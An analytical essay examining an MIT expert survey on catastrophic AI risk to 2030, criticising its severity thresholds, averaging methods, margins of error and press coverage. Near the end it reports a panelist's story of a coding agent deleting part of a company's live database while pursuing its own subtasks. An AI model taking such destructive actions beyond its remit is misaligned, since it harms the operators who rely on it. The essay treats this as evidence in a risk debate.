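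AI companies have used similar figures. According to Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, OpenAI's safety framework sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's original policy referred to a similar level, but later versions gave no figure.

Two US state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the survey does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The survey's threshold is 100 times higher for financial damage and 20,000 times higher for deaths. Sixty deaths would be a catastrophe under either law but only "substantial" harm in the survey.

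The wording of the scale makes $100 billion sound larger than it is. The financial part of the catastrophic level reads "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", followed by the dollar range. But $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and losing it would not collapse the economy of any large country. An expert who relied on the words would have given a much lower probability than one who relied on the number.

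Raising the catastrophic threshold to $100 billion also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, because the severe level still ends at $10 billion. One panelist asked which level to choose for losses in that range. An expert who saw a 20% chance of a loss in that range and a 5% chance of a larger one could give a catastrophic probability of 5% or 25%, depending on which level they chose.

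Saeri and colleagues knew about the gap but decided that a sixth level would add to the experts' mental effort without improving precision much. They could instead have closed the gap by extending the severe level to $100 billion. That level would then have covered a thousandfold range of losses, still narrower than the ten-thousandfold range of deaths it already covers.

### One event or five years of losses

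The question doesn't specify whether the harm must come from one event or may build up over the five years. Some of the published comments divide the $100 billion across the period, which gives a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. One panelist wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed that threshold. The same claim appears in a comment about cyberattacks involving AI, and the $20 billion figure also appears in comments on false information and discrimination. The comments are anonymous and similar in style, so one person may have written several, although the researchers say they chose excerpts that reflected patterns across multiple experts.

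These claims are wrong if the survey's $100 billion threshold applies to a single event. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017, cost at most $10 billion. The claims are at least plausible if the threshold applies to cumulative losses, since Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that all cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, or $100 billion about every ten weeks.

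Saeri and colleagues cite this estimate as their evidence that $10 billion was too low. By the same logic, $100 billion is also too low, unless experts count only the cybercrime that AI causes.

The estimate itself is rough. Lukosiute and colleagues, who work at the research organization GovAI, reviewed 27 earlier figures that ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. They then built their own from three parts:

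- About $200 billion in losses to individuals, scaled up from a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults.
- About $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, scaled up from a British government survey.
- About $100 billion in spending on defences, from the published summaries of market research.

They scaled the American and British figures to the whole world by GDP, which assumes that cybercrime costs are proportional to the size of an economy. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

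The calculation for individuals also contains an inconsistency. The American survey covered six types of crime, so Lukosiute and colleagues divide the losses it found by the share of all cybercrime that those six represent. They list the share as 14%, but their formula uses 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate for individuals from about $207 billion a year to about $444 billion, and the total for all cybercrime to nearly $750 billion, which is still inside their confidence interval. Anterola and colleagues sensibly use the $500 billion only as a guide to the order of magnitude. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

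The total also includes many costs unrelated to AI, and it counts spending on defences, which is a cost of crime but not a "direct financial loss", the phrase the scale uses at its lower levels. For AI-enabled cybercrime to cost $20 billion a year, AI would have to play a part in 4% of the $500 billion, or 20% if the true total is only $100 billion. Both are possible, but many of the same criminals would have managed without AI, so AI can play a part in a crime without causing it.

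Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion in one year, and that a steady 4% increase would add as much over five years. They also warn that the data are too poor to show such an increase directly, even afterwards. If AI caused cybercrime to pass the survey's cumulative threshold, researchers might be unable to prove it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* avoids part of this problem by applying a similar scale to individual incidents, but it therefore misses harms that build up across many events, such as people losing work to AI. The survey needed to include such harms because several of its categories consist almost entirely of them. It could have made this clearer by stating that losses should be added up over the five years.

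Most panelists probably didn't add up the losses and count every crime that involved AI. If they had, the average for weapons and cyberattacks would be much closer to 100% than to 21%. But a few people reading the question this way could have raised the average a lot. If, hypothetically, 12 of the category's 84 raters had answered 90%, the other 72 would have needed to average only 9.5% to produce the published 21%. This example doesn't show how many panelists actually read the question this way.

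### Gross and net harm

AI can destroy one person's income while making someone else richer. The scale has levels for losses but no instructions about gains, so panelists had to decide whether to subtract gains from losses.

If AI puts a million software engineers out of work for a year and each had earned $100,000, they lose $100 billion between them, which meets the financial threshold for a catastrophe. A panelist who rated inequality and unemployment pointed out that this could happen even in a future where society as a whole is flourishing. Software might become much cheaper, and most of the engineers might find other work the following year. If losses may accumulate, 200,000 engineers out of work for all five years would also meet the threshold.

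There are good reasons to count only the losses, or gross harm. The people who gain from cheaper software rarely compensate the engineers, and a government planning unemployment support needs to know how many people will lose their jobs, whatever happens to profits elsewhere. But by this standard, almost any major technology is a catastrophe. One panelist who rated power centralization counted investors' losses in AI start-ups that bigger rivals might crush, and placed them at the severe level. Few people would call those losses a severe harm to society.

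Another panelist asked whether to measure harm absolutely or against what would have happened without AI. Their example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The panelist supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. Without the formula, doctors might use an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't cover, so the patients might do no better. An absolute count would include all the deaths, but a comparison with the alternative might include few or none.

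This ambiguity affects economic and social categories more than weapons. A pandemic that kills two million people has no large group of beneficiaries to weigh against the deaths. The average estimates for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even under pragmatic mitigations, but they don't show whether experts had in mind mass hardship or a large but bearable change in who does which jobs.

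### Levels that present harm has already passed

The two lowest levels cover harms with no deaths and no loss above $1 million. Because the highest harm determines the level, a single death anywhere in the world moves a risk to the third level. Several panelists argued that this has already happened for many of the 24 categories.

One rater of disinformation and influence gave the bottom two levels only 0.1% because AI-assisted disinformation had already led to deaths in Ukraine and Russia. A rater of competitive dynamics gave no weight to minor harm because people had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, which the rater blamed on the pressure to keep users engaged. A rater of overreliance found negligible harm hard to imagine after lawyers had filed court papers citing cases that AI had invented, a mistake that could easily cost $10,000 each time. The panelist who counted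 drone casualties thought dangerous capabilities had already reached the severe level.

If these experts are right, harm in many categories is already substantial, so only the top three of the scale's five levels are usable. An expert who accepts this must divide all 100 points among substantial, severe and catastrophic harm, and having fewer levels may itself increase the share given to catastrophic harm.

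Not everyone used the scale this way. One panelist wrote that environmental harm stays "limited to minor or moderate levels" in companies with good environmental governance. That may be true of a single company, but the question was about the whole world. Other experts may have put points on the lower levels because they were thinking of a typical incident, or because they subtracted AI's benefits. The averages combine these answers with those of people who took the scale literally.

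### AI welfare

AI welfare concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. It was the least discussed subject in the repository, appearing in only 3% of the documents. Saeri and colleagues included it in the survey, where 48 panelists claimed relevant knowledge, but left the results out of their main figures.

Their reason is that all ten areas of the scale describe harm to people, their institutions or their surroundings, and none describes harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to "use the Human/Civil Rights column and adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many found that difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a judgment about the risk. The scale also leaves out animals, so the researchers think they have probably undercounted harm to animals.

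The comments show that experts were rating different things. One was more than 99.999% confident that the risk would not materialize, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might quickly exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Because the scale stops at level 5, this enormous but very unlikely harm barely affects the rating. Another thought current systems almost certainly had no welfare to protect, and expected humans to be harmed by the bad decisions of people who wrongly believed that AI systems could suffer.

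Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to treat the low ratings as evidence that AI welfare is unimportant. Leaving the category out of the figures was therefore sensible, but they still included it in the totals. Their statement that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% catastrophic probability under pragmatic mitigations relies on an AI welfare rating they consider unreliable. The headline of 18 out of 24 also counts AI welfare among the 24. If AI welfare is one of the six categories below 10%, as its low ratings suggest, 18 out of 23 would be a fairer count.

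## How individual answers became "18 of 24"

Whether or not AI welfare belongs in the total, the 18 is a count of categories whose average answer reached 10%. Each average combines the answers of between 34 and 163 people, who disagreed widely. The question format, the feedback between rounds and the final arithmetic all helped determine which categories reached 10%.

### From question to average

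According to MIT FutureTech, the question was how likely each of the five levels of harm was to occur "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". Panelists divided their 100 points among the levels twice, once for business as usual and once for pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues chose this over asking for a single level, which would have hidden each expert's uncertainty.

An expert's percentages for the levels of harm must add up to 100%, but taken literally, the question allows more than one level to apply. Over five years, one risk can cause both thousands of minor harms and a catastrophe, so an expert might think minor harm certain and catastrophe 10% likely, which adds up to 110%. The format works only with the instruction to use the highest level that applies. The expert then puts 10 points on catastrophic harm and divides the other 90 according to how bad the worst outcome would be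 without a catastrophe.

One panelist who rated discrimination explained their scores in writing. Under business as usual, they put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophic harm, because they expected biased systems for hiring, credit and health care to spread without adequate safeguards. Under pragmatic mitigations, they put 60 points on substantial harm and 20 on severe harm, because they thought audits and human oversight would help but competitive pressure would lead some organizations to get around these safeguards. They didn't mention the other 20 points, which presumably went to the two lowest levels.

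Between rounds, panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings, along with the comments and the language-model summaries. The November summary on the risk of AI pursuing its own goals began with "concerned experts", one of whom expected that by 2030 AI models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. It then reported that "skepticism dominates" about whether mitigations would be enough. Near the end, it covered the experts who doubted that AI has goals.

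That summary condensed comments from a category that 125 panelists claimed to know, but there were only 12 of them. A histogram gives each rater equal weight, but written feedback gives more influence to the few people who write it, and a summary may give extra influence to whichever view it presents first. Saeri and colleagues say they checked everything language models produced for the study, but they don't report whether the summaries changed anyone's ratings.

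Some panelists clearly read the feedback and argued with it rather than simply conforming. One complained that other experts underestimated how often users deliberately prompt AI to produce toxic content. Another was surprised that so few people saw arts and recreation as highly exposed to such content. A third dismissed the view that biased outputs come from choices about training data as "a mere hand-waving argument".

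The overall effect of the feedback is harder to judge, because Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the averages moved between rounds. The questionnaire kept earlier answers, so an unchanged number could mean that a panelist had considered the other arguments and rejected them, or was in a hurry. Panelists had plenty of reason to hurry, since one with eight categories faced 80 numbers on severity alone, plus 224 ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

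Finally, the team averaged the points raters had given each level. The panelist who gave catastrophic discrimination no points was one of 100 people who said they knew that category. If the other 99 had averaged exactly 10%, this answer would have lowered the category's average to 9.9%, below the 10% threshold.

Saeri and colleagues also alternate between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" when they describe the 18 categories. The difference matters only if an average was exactly 10%, and the 10% cutoff is itself arbitrary.

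### Mean severity

The catastrophic probability uses only the points on the highest level. To rank the categories by severity, the team used all five levels, numbering them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weighting each number by its probability:

Mean severity = (1 × negligible) + (2 × minor) + (3 × substantial) + (4 × severe) + (5 × catastrophic)

For the panelist who rated discrimination, this gives 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.3. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example of a more spread-out answer, with 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. The score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

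The formula treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the step from severe to catastrophic covers far more harm than the step from negligible to minor. In MIT FutureTech's example, catastrophic harm contributes 0.25 of the 2.55, or about a tenth. If each level instead counts as the smallest financial loss it covers, the 5% chance of a catastrophic loss of $100 billion adds $5 billion to the expected loss, while the 15% chance of a severe loss of $100 million adds $15 million. Catastrophic harm then makes up more than 99% of the expected loss.

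Mean severity therefore roughly measures where on the scale experts expect the worst harm to fall. This is quite different from the likelihood-weighted impact that ISO 31000 recommends for setting priorities. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both scored 3.49, although experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second.

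MIT FutureTech also charts the combined probability of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm, which is 50% in its example. That number is useful to anyone who would act on the risk of a few dozen deaths and doesn't need to know whether a million people might die.

### Mean and median

Suppose ten experts rate a category. Eight give catastrophe a 3% chance and two give it 60%. The mean is 14.4%, so the category would count among the 18. The median, the middle answer when all ten are in order, is 3%.

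A good argument for the mean is that a reader who can't tell which of the ten experts is right, and so trusts them all equally, should put the chance of catastrophe at 14.4%. The median would stay at 3% even if the two worried experts had said 100%, which seems to give their warning too little weight. The means of the five levels also add up to 100%, which the medians usually don't.

A few people can determine the result when answers are combined with a mean. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which reduces the influence of high outliers when most answers are low. In the example, this gives about 6%. The same ten answers produce 3%, 6% or 14%, depending on the method, and only the mean passes the 10% line.

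Whichever method is right, the usual description of the result is misleading in a case like this. Saeri and colleagues write that "experts judged 18 of 24 risks" to have more than a 10% probability of catastrophe, but eight of the ten experts in the example put the probability at 10% or less. It would be more accurate to say that the experts' estimates averaged more than 10%.

The headline figures are all means. Saeri and colleagues say that the medians for expected harm cluster around "substantial", the middle of the scale, and that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. When answers diverge this much, the mean can be far from the median. Medians for the catastrophic level would be easy to add, since the individual answers are public.

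### Margins of error

Saeri and colleagues calculated margins of error by bootstrapping. For a category with 120 raters, a computer draws 120 of their answers at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It averages the drawn answers, then repeats this many times. The margin of error spans the middle 95% of those averages.

The paper gives the intervals as numbers for the five categories with the highest mean severity. The last column below is a rough estimate of the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average. It is calculated from the width of each interval and the number of people who claimed to know the category.

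| Risk category | Catastrophic probability | 95% interval | Estimated spread of answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 27 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 29 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 29 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 20 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 20 |

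Four of the five stay above 10% even at the lower end of the interval. The lower end for false information is 10% or less, so at most 17 of the 18 categories are clearly above 10%.

For the other categories, whether the whole interval is above 10% depends on the average and the number of raters. If their answers were about as spread out as those in the table, a category with 100 raters would need an average of roughly 14% to 16%. AI pursuing its own goals, with an average of about 17% and 125 raters, probably passes. Environmental harm is doubtful because, although PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts its business-as-usual figure at 17%, it had only 34 raters, so the bottom of its interval would be somewhere between 7% and 10%.

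In all five categories, the spread is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below 0%, many people must have given low numbers and a smaller group very high ones. For false information, 61 raters at 5% and ten at 60% would produce almost exactly the published average and nearly the estimated spread. Other patterns would fit too, including some with a median of 10%. If the averages included only the panelists who finished all three rounds, the estimated spreads would be about a tenth smaller, but the conclusion would be the same.

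The intervals show how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for worried people being more likely to volunteer, experts reading the scale differently, or the whole field being wrong. If the experts shared a mistake, surveying more of them would narrow the intervals without correcting it.

The 18 results are also not independent of one another. The average panelist rated more than eight categories, so one very pessimistic person could raise eight averages. Suppose a tenth of the raters in every category answered 70% and everyone else averaged 4%. Every category would average 10.6%, and the headline would be 24 out of 24, even though nine in ten experts had given low numbers throughout. The actual averages vary too much for this to explain everything, but a small, consistently alarmed group could account for a good part of the 18.

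### The pull of an even split

The list of levels may have affected the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people who divide probability among options lean towards giving each option the same amount. They attribute this to people starting from an even split and not moving far enough from it. The effect is called partition dependence because the result depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

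An even split across five levels puts 20% on each, including catastrophe. If the team had divided the catastrophic level in two, for example at a loss of $1 trillion, an even split across the six levels would have put 33% on losses above $100 billion, even though the actual risk would have been the same.

An expert who privately believed that a catastrophe had a 1% chance would need to move almost halfway towards an even split to answer 10%. One who believed 5% would need to move a third of the way. Neither shift seems impossible if the expert was tired by the eighth category.

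Some of the results are consistent with this effect. Even under pragmatic mitigations, no category averaged less than 5%, including toxic content and unequal performance, though it is hard to see how either could cause a million deaths or the collapse of democracy. One rater of toxic content wrote that catastrophe from it alone was unlikely within five years, but that "a small tail risk is retained". Raters may feel that leaving a box empty is overconfident and that putting a few points in it is harmless. If half the raters of a category put 5 points on catastrophe when they thought the chance was 0.5%, the average would rise by more than two percentage points.

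Other results show that the panel didn't spread its points evenly. For dangerous capabilities, the mean severity and catastrophic probability imply that the points below the catastrophic level had an average severity of about 3.1, compared with 2.5 if they had been spread evenly over those four levels. The panelist who rated discrimination used only two of the five levels. Average severity also fell in every category when experts considered pragmatic mitigations, whereas an even split would have given the same average both times.

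These figures also put a rough limit on how much the pull towards an even split could have raised the estimates. Under pragmatic mitigations, the estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome from competitive dynamics was 7%. A true belief can't be below zero, so the pull added at most seven points to that estimate. If it was equally strong in all categories and both scenarios, it added at most seven points to any other estimate.

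That limit matters much more for the weaker results. At the maximum pull, a published average of 10% would mean a true average belief of 4% to 5%, and false information would drop to about 9%. Any category with a published average below about 13.5% would fall under the line. Dangerous capabilities would barely change, because its average was already close to an even split. If anything, the pull would have slightly lowered its published average.

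Some panelists, however, thought harm in their category had already passed the two lowest levels. If they split their probability evenly over the remaining three, they would put 33% on catastrophe. If everyone had reasoned that way, the same seven-point limit would lower the figure for dangerous capabilities to about 18%, still well above the line.

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, so a panel of specialists should be less prone to it. But they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis, who might be expected to avoid it. The team could measure the bias by splitting the catastrophic level in two for half of a future panel. If those experts gave the two new levels a much higher combined probability than the others gave the single level, the format would be responsible for part of the answer.

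### Does the Delphi method make estimates more accurate?

The extra rounds can correct some mistakes. Someone who misread a definition may notice when a histogram shows their answer far from everyone else's. Researchers have also studied whether extra rounds bring the final average closer to the truth, but mainly on questions with known answers.

Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed this research in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of answers given separately in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary groups that met and talked, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of combining opinions.

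This is moderately encouraging for the MIT survey, which could instead have stopped after September and averaged the answers. But many of the experiments used students and almanac-style questions, such as the size of a population, where feedback can spread what the better-informed participants know. No panelist knows how many catastrophes AI will cause by 2030, so the feedback could spread a persuasive mistake as easily as a good argument.

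Harold Sackman of RAND, where the Delphi method began, made the best-known attack on it in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He argued that Delphi studies ignored the normal standards for designing questionnaires and choosing experts. He thought that anonymity let people give careless answers without having to defend them, and that feedback produced agreement by pressuring people whose answers were unusual; agreement produced that way doesn't show that anyone is right.

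The MIT team avoided some of these faults. It tested the questionnaire beforehand, set entry requirements, and invited reasons as well as numbers. It also let disagreement about catastrophe stand, and the wide spread of final answers suggests that few people gave in to pressure. Sackman's complaint about accountability still applies, because panelists answered anonymously and can't be held individually accountable for wrong predictions.

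Saeri and colleagues could show what effect the second and third rounds had by publishing the September averages next to the November ones. If the averages barely changed, the survey is in effect a large one-round poll, and the evidence for the Delphi method adds little to its credibility. If they changed a lot, the written comments might explain why.

### Why the 18 figures can't be combined

The 18 probabilities of 10% or more can't be added to get one probability of an AI catastrophe, because the total would be at least 180%. Adding them would be valid only if no two of the catastrophes could happen together, and a total above 100% means that some of them can.

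A more sophisticated method is to treat the categories as independent, like 18 rolls of a ten-sided die. The chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes is then 0.9 to the 18th power, or 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of at least one. With the published figures for the five most severe categories and 10% for the other 13, the chance of at least one rises to more than 90%.

At the other extreme, the same events might account for all 18 figures. Every catastrophe in the other 17 categories would then also count under dangerous capabilities, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than that category's 21.5%.

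The true probability could lie anywhere between these figures. As an invented example, suppose AI development has a 20% chance of going badly overall. If it goes badly, each of the 18 categories has a 45% chance of catastrophe, and if it goes well, each has a 1.25% chance. Every category then has an overall probability of 10%, as in the independent case, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 36% instead of 85%.

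The survey had no overall question, so it can't show which of these cases is closest. Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, which seems very likely because one reckless release could count under several categories.

Because experts disagree, two panels can also produce the same 18 averages while holding very different views of the overall risk from AI. If a tenth of a panel were sure of catastrophe in every category and the rest thought it impossible in any, each category would average 10%, and so would the panel's estimate of at least one catastrophe. If each category instead had its own small group of alarmed specialists, the category averages could be the same, but more people would expect at least one catastrophe, so the average estimate of that could be far higher.

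Even the lower limit of 21.5% holds only for the experts who rated dangerous capabilities, who were fewer than half of the panel. It is their average for that category, so their average for a catastrophe of any kind could not consistently be lower. It isn't a minimum for all 272 experts, because the others might have given lower figures for dangerous capabilities and for AI overall.

In MIT Sloan's press release, Thompson calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability "across so many areas". The number of areas is weaker evidence than it seems. If the panel had a few shared scenarios in mind, a longer list of categories would have produced more results above 10% without any increase in actual risk. The case for worry rests mostly on the highest estimates, which would be alarming on their own.

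To get an overall figure, the researchers would also need to ask the experts how likely at least one catastrophic outcome from AI, of any kind, is by 2030. Comparing each expert's answer with their ratings of the categories would also show how much they thought the categories overlapped.

### How the press read the numbers

On 29 July 2026, International Business Times published *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), whose headline continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The "one in five" comes from the 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities, which is the average probability that raters gave to a catastrophe, not the share of scientists who hold a belief.

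An average of 21.5% could mean that every rater answered 21.5% and all see a serious danger, or that about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the others ruled it out. The headline also changes what the probability refers to. The question was about harm from dangerous capabilities, and an expert who thinks AI already has such capabilities may still think a catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely.

The article's opening sentence makes a different mistake by reporting the 20% figure for one category as the chance that AI will do something catastrophic. "At least 20%" would have been closer, though only some of the panel rated that category.

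The article credits its account of the survey to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, published two days earlier, which had correctly treated the figure as a probability. Its first sentence puts the odds at one in five that AI will either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that might kill millions of people. This combines two categories. If 21.5% and 21% are the chances of two separate outcomes, the chance of at least one is higher than either figure unless they always happen together. The sentence also mentions only deaths, although a financial loss of $100 billion would also have counted.

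Two of the five categories with the highest mean severity fall below 10% with mitigations, although Axios lists all five and suggests that they stay above it. Competitive dynamics falls to 7%, according to Saeri and colleagues, and PPC Land gives the same figure for false information.

Journalists could easily have picked up the confusion between probabilities and people from the project's own website. *Severity Rankings*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that includes the survey, describes the bars on one chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but each expert divided 100 points among the severity levels rather than choosing one. The initiative's *Delphi findings* similarly refers to the "percentage of expert responses" at each level. MIT FutureTech's results page correctly describes the figures as "the average allocation across all experts".

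MIT makes a subtler slip on the project's main page by stating in a heading that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. MIT correctly attributes this to the experts' judgment in the text underneath, but the heading presents their opinion as a property of the risks.

PPC Land, a trade publication, goes further and calls the estimates "calibrated expert beliefs". Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Establishing that requires comparing many of their past forecasts with what happened. The MIT team didn't do this for its panel, and it doesn't call its averages calibrated. PPC Land also names fraud and scams as the panel's most common top concern, at 27%, but the most common was weapons and cyberattacks.

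## Which risks the experts rated worst, and how much they expected mitigation to help

Dangerous capabilities had the highest catastrophic probability and tied for the highest mean severity. The second-ranked risk varies by measure, and a different category ranked first when panelists named their own top concerns. The table lists nine of the 24 categories in order of catastrophic probability under business as usual, with 95% intervals in brackets for the five with the highest mean severity. The last column shows the expected fall under pragmatic mitigations as a share of the business-as-usual figure.

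| Risk category | Mean severity | Catastrophic probability, business as usual | Catastrophic probability, pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | – | 17% | 12% | 29% |
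| AI pursuing its own goals | – | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |
| Governance failure | – | 14% | 5% to 10% | – |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% | 45% |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | Above 10% | 11% | – |

Most of these figures come from Saeri and colleagues. The business-as-usual figures for environmental harm and governance failure come from PPC Land, as does the mitigated figure for false information. The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals is the mitigated figure of 9% plus the eight-point drop that Saeri and colleagues report.

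All nine categories reached a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues show the other 15 categories only in charts. Nine of those 15 also reached 10%, and six did not. Overreliance, which ranked 20th for mean severity, and AI welfare are probably among the six, but this is a guess, because a category with low mean severity can still have a fairly high probability of catastrophe.

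### A near-tie on mean severity

The five categories that Saeri and colleagues call the most severe are within 0.05 points of one another on a scale from 1 to 5, and three have the same score to two decimal places. These gaps are too small to rank the categories. If individual scores typically differ from the average by half a point, the average from the 68 people who rated competitive dynamics has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, more than twice the gap between first and fifth place. If just two of the 71 people who rated false information had each scored it 1.8 points higher, its average would have matched the top score.

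The five risks differ much more in their probability of catastrophic harm, which ranges from 21.5% down to 12.8%. False information has the lowest probability, and it makes the list because experts expected harm in the middle of the scale. Leaving out the points on catastrophic harm, the rest average 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. Experts seem to have been fairly sure that false information would do substantial or severe harm, such as dozens of deaths or many millions of dollars in losses, but less inclined to think it would cause a catastrophe.

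### Reasons for the five highest ratings

The published comments on dangerous capabilities are mostly about speed. One panelist wrote that more capable models, AI agents that use software tools, and openly available models were advancing faster than testing and governance. Another argued that dangerous abilities emerge as developers scale systems up and are therefore hard to predict and control. A panelist who chose the category as a top concern thought nobody could contain such abilities once they had spread, yet called the risk "low-probability but high-impact". The raters' average estimate was one chance in five, which is not low. Many raters probably agreed with this panelist, while a smaller group with very high estimates pulled the average up.

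Slattery explained to Burnham that AI makes difficult and dangerous tasks easier, including persuasion, surveillance, deepfakes and even building chemical or biological weapons. People could already do all of these things. If that is the main danger, the size of the risk depends heavily on how many people want to cause mass harm but have lacked the skill. Knowing about AI does little to help estimate that number.

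On weapons and cyberattacks, Slattery pointed out that AI is especially good at writing code and that most modern infrastructure runs on software. In tests on AI projects, one panelist had seen criminals building AI into their hacking tools and selling the tools as services. Another cited the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The panelist wrote that if the trend continued, agents would be able to overcome any digital security problem by 2030 that anyone can solve today. The panelist added that organizations with enough money might keep up their defences, but the average person would not.

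The published comments on this category are nearly all about hacking, although the category also includes bioweapons and autonomous weapons. One rater expected cyberattacks to reach the catastrophic level even with mitigation, but compared them to earthquakes, which people in exposed areas learn to prepare for and rebuild after. If many raters had similarly expensive but survivable events in mind, the 21% reflects expectations of $100 billion losses more than of a million deaths.

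One panelist expected competitive dynamics to lead firms to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. The panelist thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take the whole market. Another warned that companies might proceed unwisely with self-improving AI and that the race might worsen tensions between countries. Slattery called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so much of the harm in its 16.6% also belongs to other categories.

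The comments on power centralization describe a self-reinforcing process in which the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it and can spend the profits on more computing power. One panelist expected the richest AI companies to run out of useful ways to reinvest and start buying land, housing and mines, which would raise prices for everyone else. Another feared that countries in the global north would pull further ahead of those without the same access to AI.

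One figure in these comments on power is badly wrong. A panelist wrote that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, had roughly quadrupled their share of it within five years, to 38%. PPC Land repeats this as a "striking empirical observation", but the ten largest already made up more than a quarter of the index in 2020. The claim also doesn't fit the panelist's own forecast. They expected about 75% after five more years of the same trend, but another quadrupling would give an impossible 152%. Panelists saw one another's comments between rounds, so an error like this could have influenced their ratings.

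Experts who rated the risk of false information disagreed about whether AI makes an old problem much worse. One described volunteers who maintain software that governments and large companies depend on, and who now struggle with false bug reports written by AI. Another imagined a single viral post about a country's trade balance leading to tariffs worth trillions of dollars. A third argued that the extra harm is limited, since people already know little about most subjects and pick up misinformation from sources such as television news. That argument was about how vulnerable the public is, but it applies equally to severity. The tariff example assumes a government that would set trade policy on the basis of an unchecked post, and such a government could make the same mistake without AI.

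### Environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals

The experts gave two risk categories outside the top five for mean severity a probability of catastrophe of about 17% each, well above their estimate for false information, which was in the top five.

AI pursuing its own goals probably has a lower mean severity because its raters expected very different futures. One panelist predicted a growing number of narrow AI agents, each maximizing something like profit or user engagement, and expected their many small failures to add up to significant economic and social damage. That expert put most points in the middle of the scale, and explained that someone who expected a single superintelligence would see a more binary outcome, with the system either aligned or catastrophic. A panel that includes people with both expectations can assign a high probability to catastrophe without producing an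 unusually high mean severity.

Raters also differed over what counts as an AI's own goal. One panelist answered colleagues who denied that AI has any goals by citing a story about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks. The loss was perhaps a few thousand dollars, but the same mistake in a national database of air passengers would cause chaos, and an AI system running laboratory experiments might create a dangerous virus while solving a problem people had given it. Counting such subtasks as an AI's own goals is sensible, because the harm is the same whether or not the system "really" wanted anything, but it makes the category much broader than the rebellious-machine scenario its name suggests.

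The figure for environmental harm is harder to accept. On the severity scale, environmental damage is catastrophic only if it devastates at least a continent. PPC Land supports the panel's concern with an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will more than double their electricity use by 2030, and a 2026 study that found land around data centres warms by about 2°C on average after they open. But that warming is local, and even doubling data centres' electricity use seems very unlikely to devastate a continent within five years.

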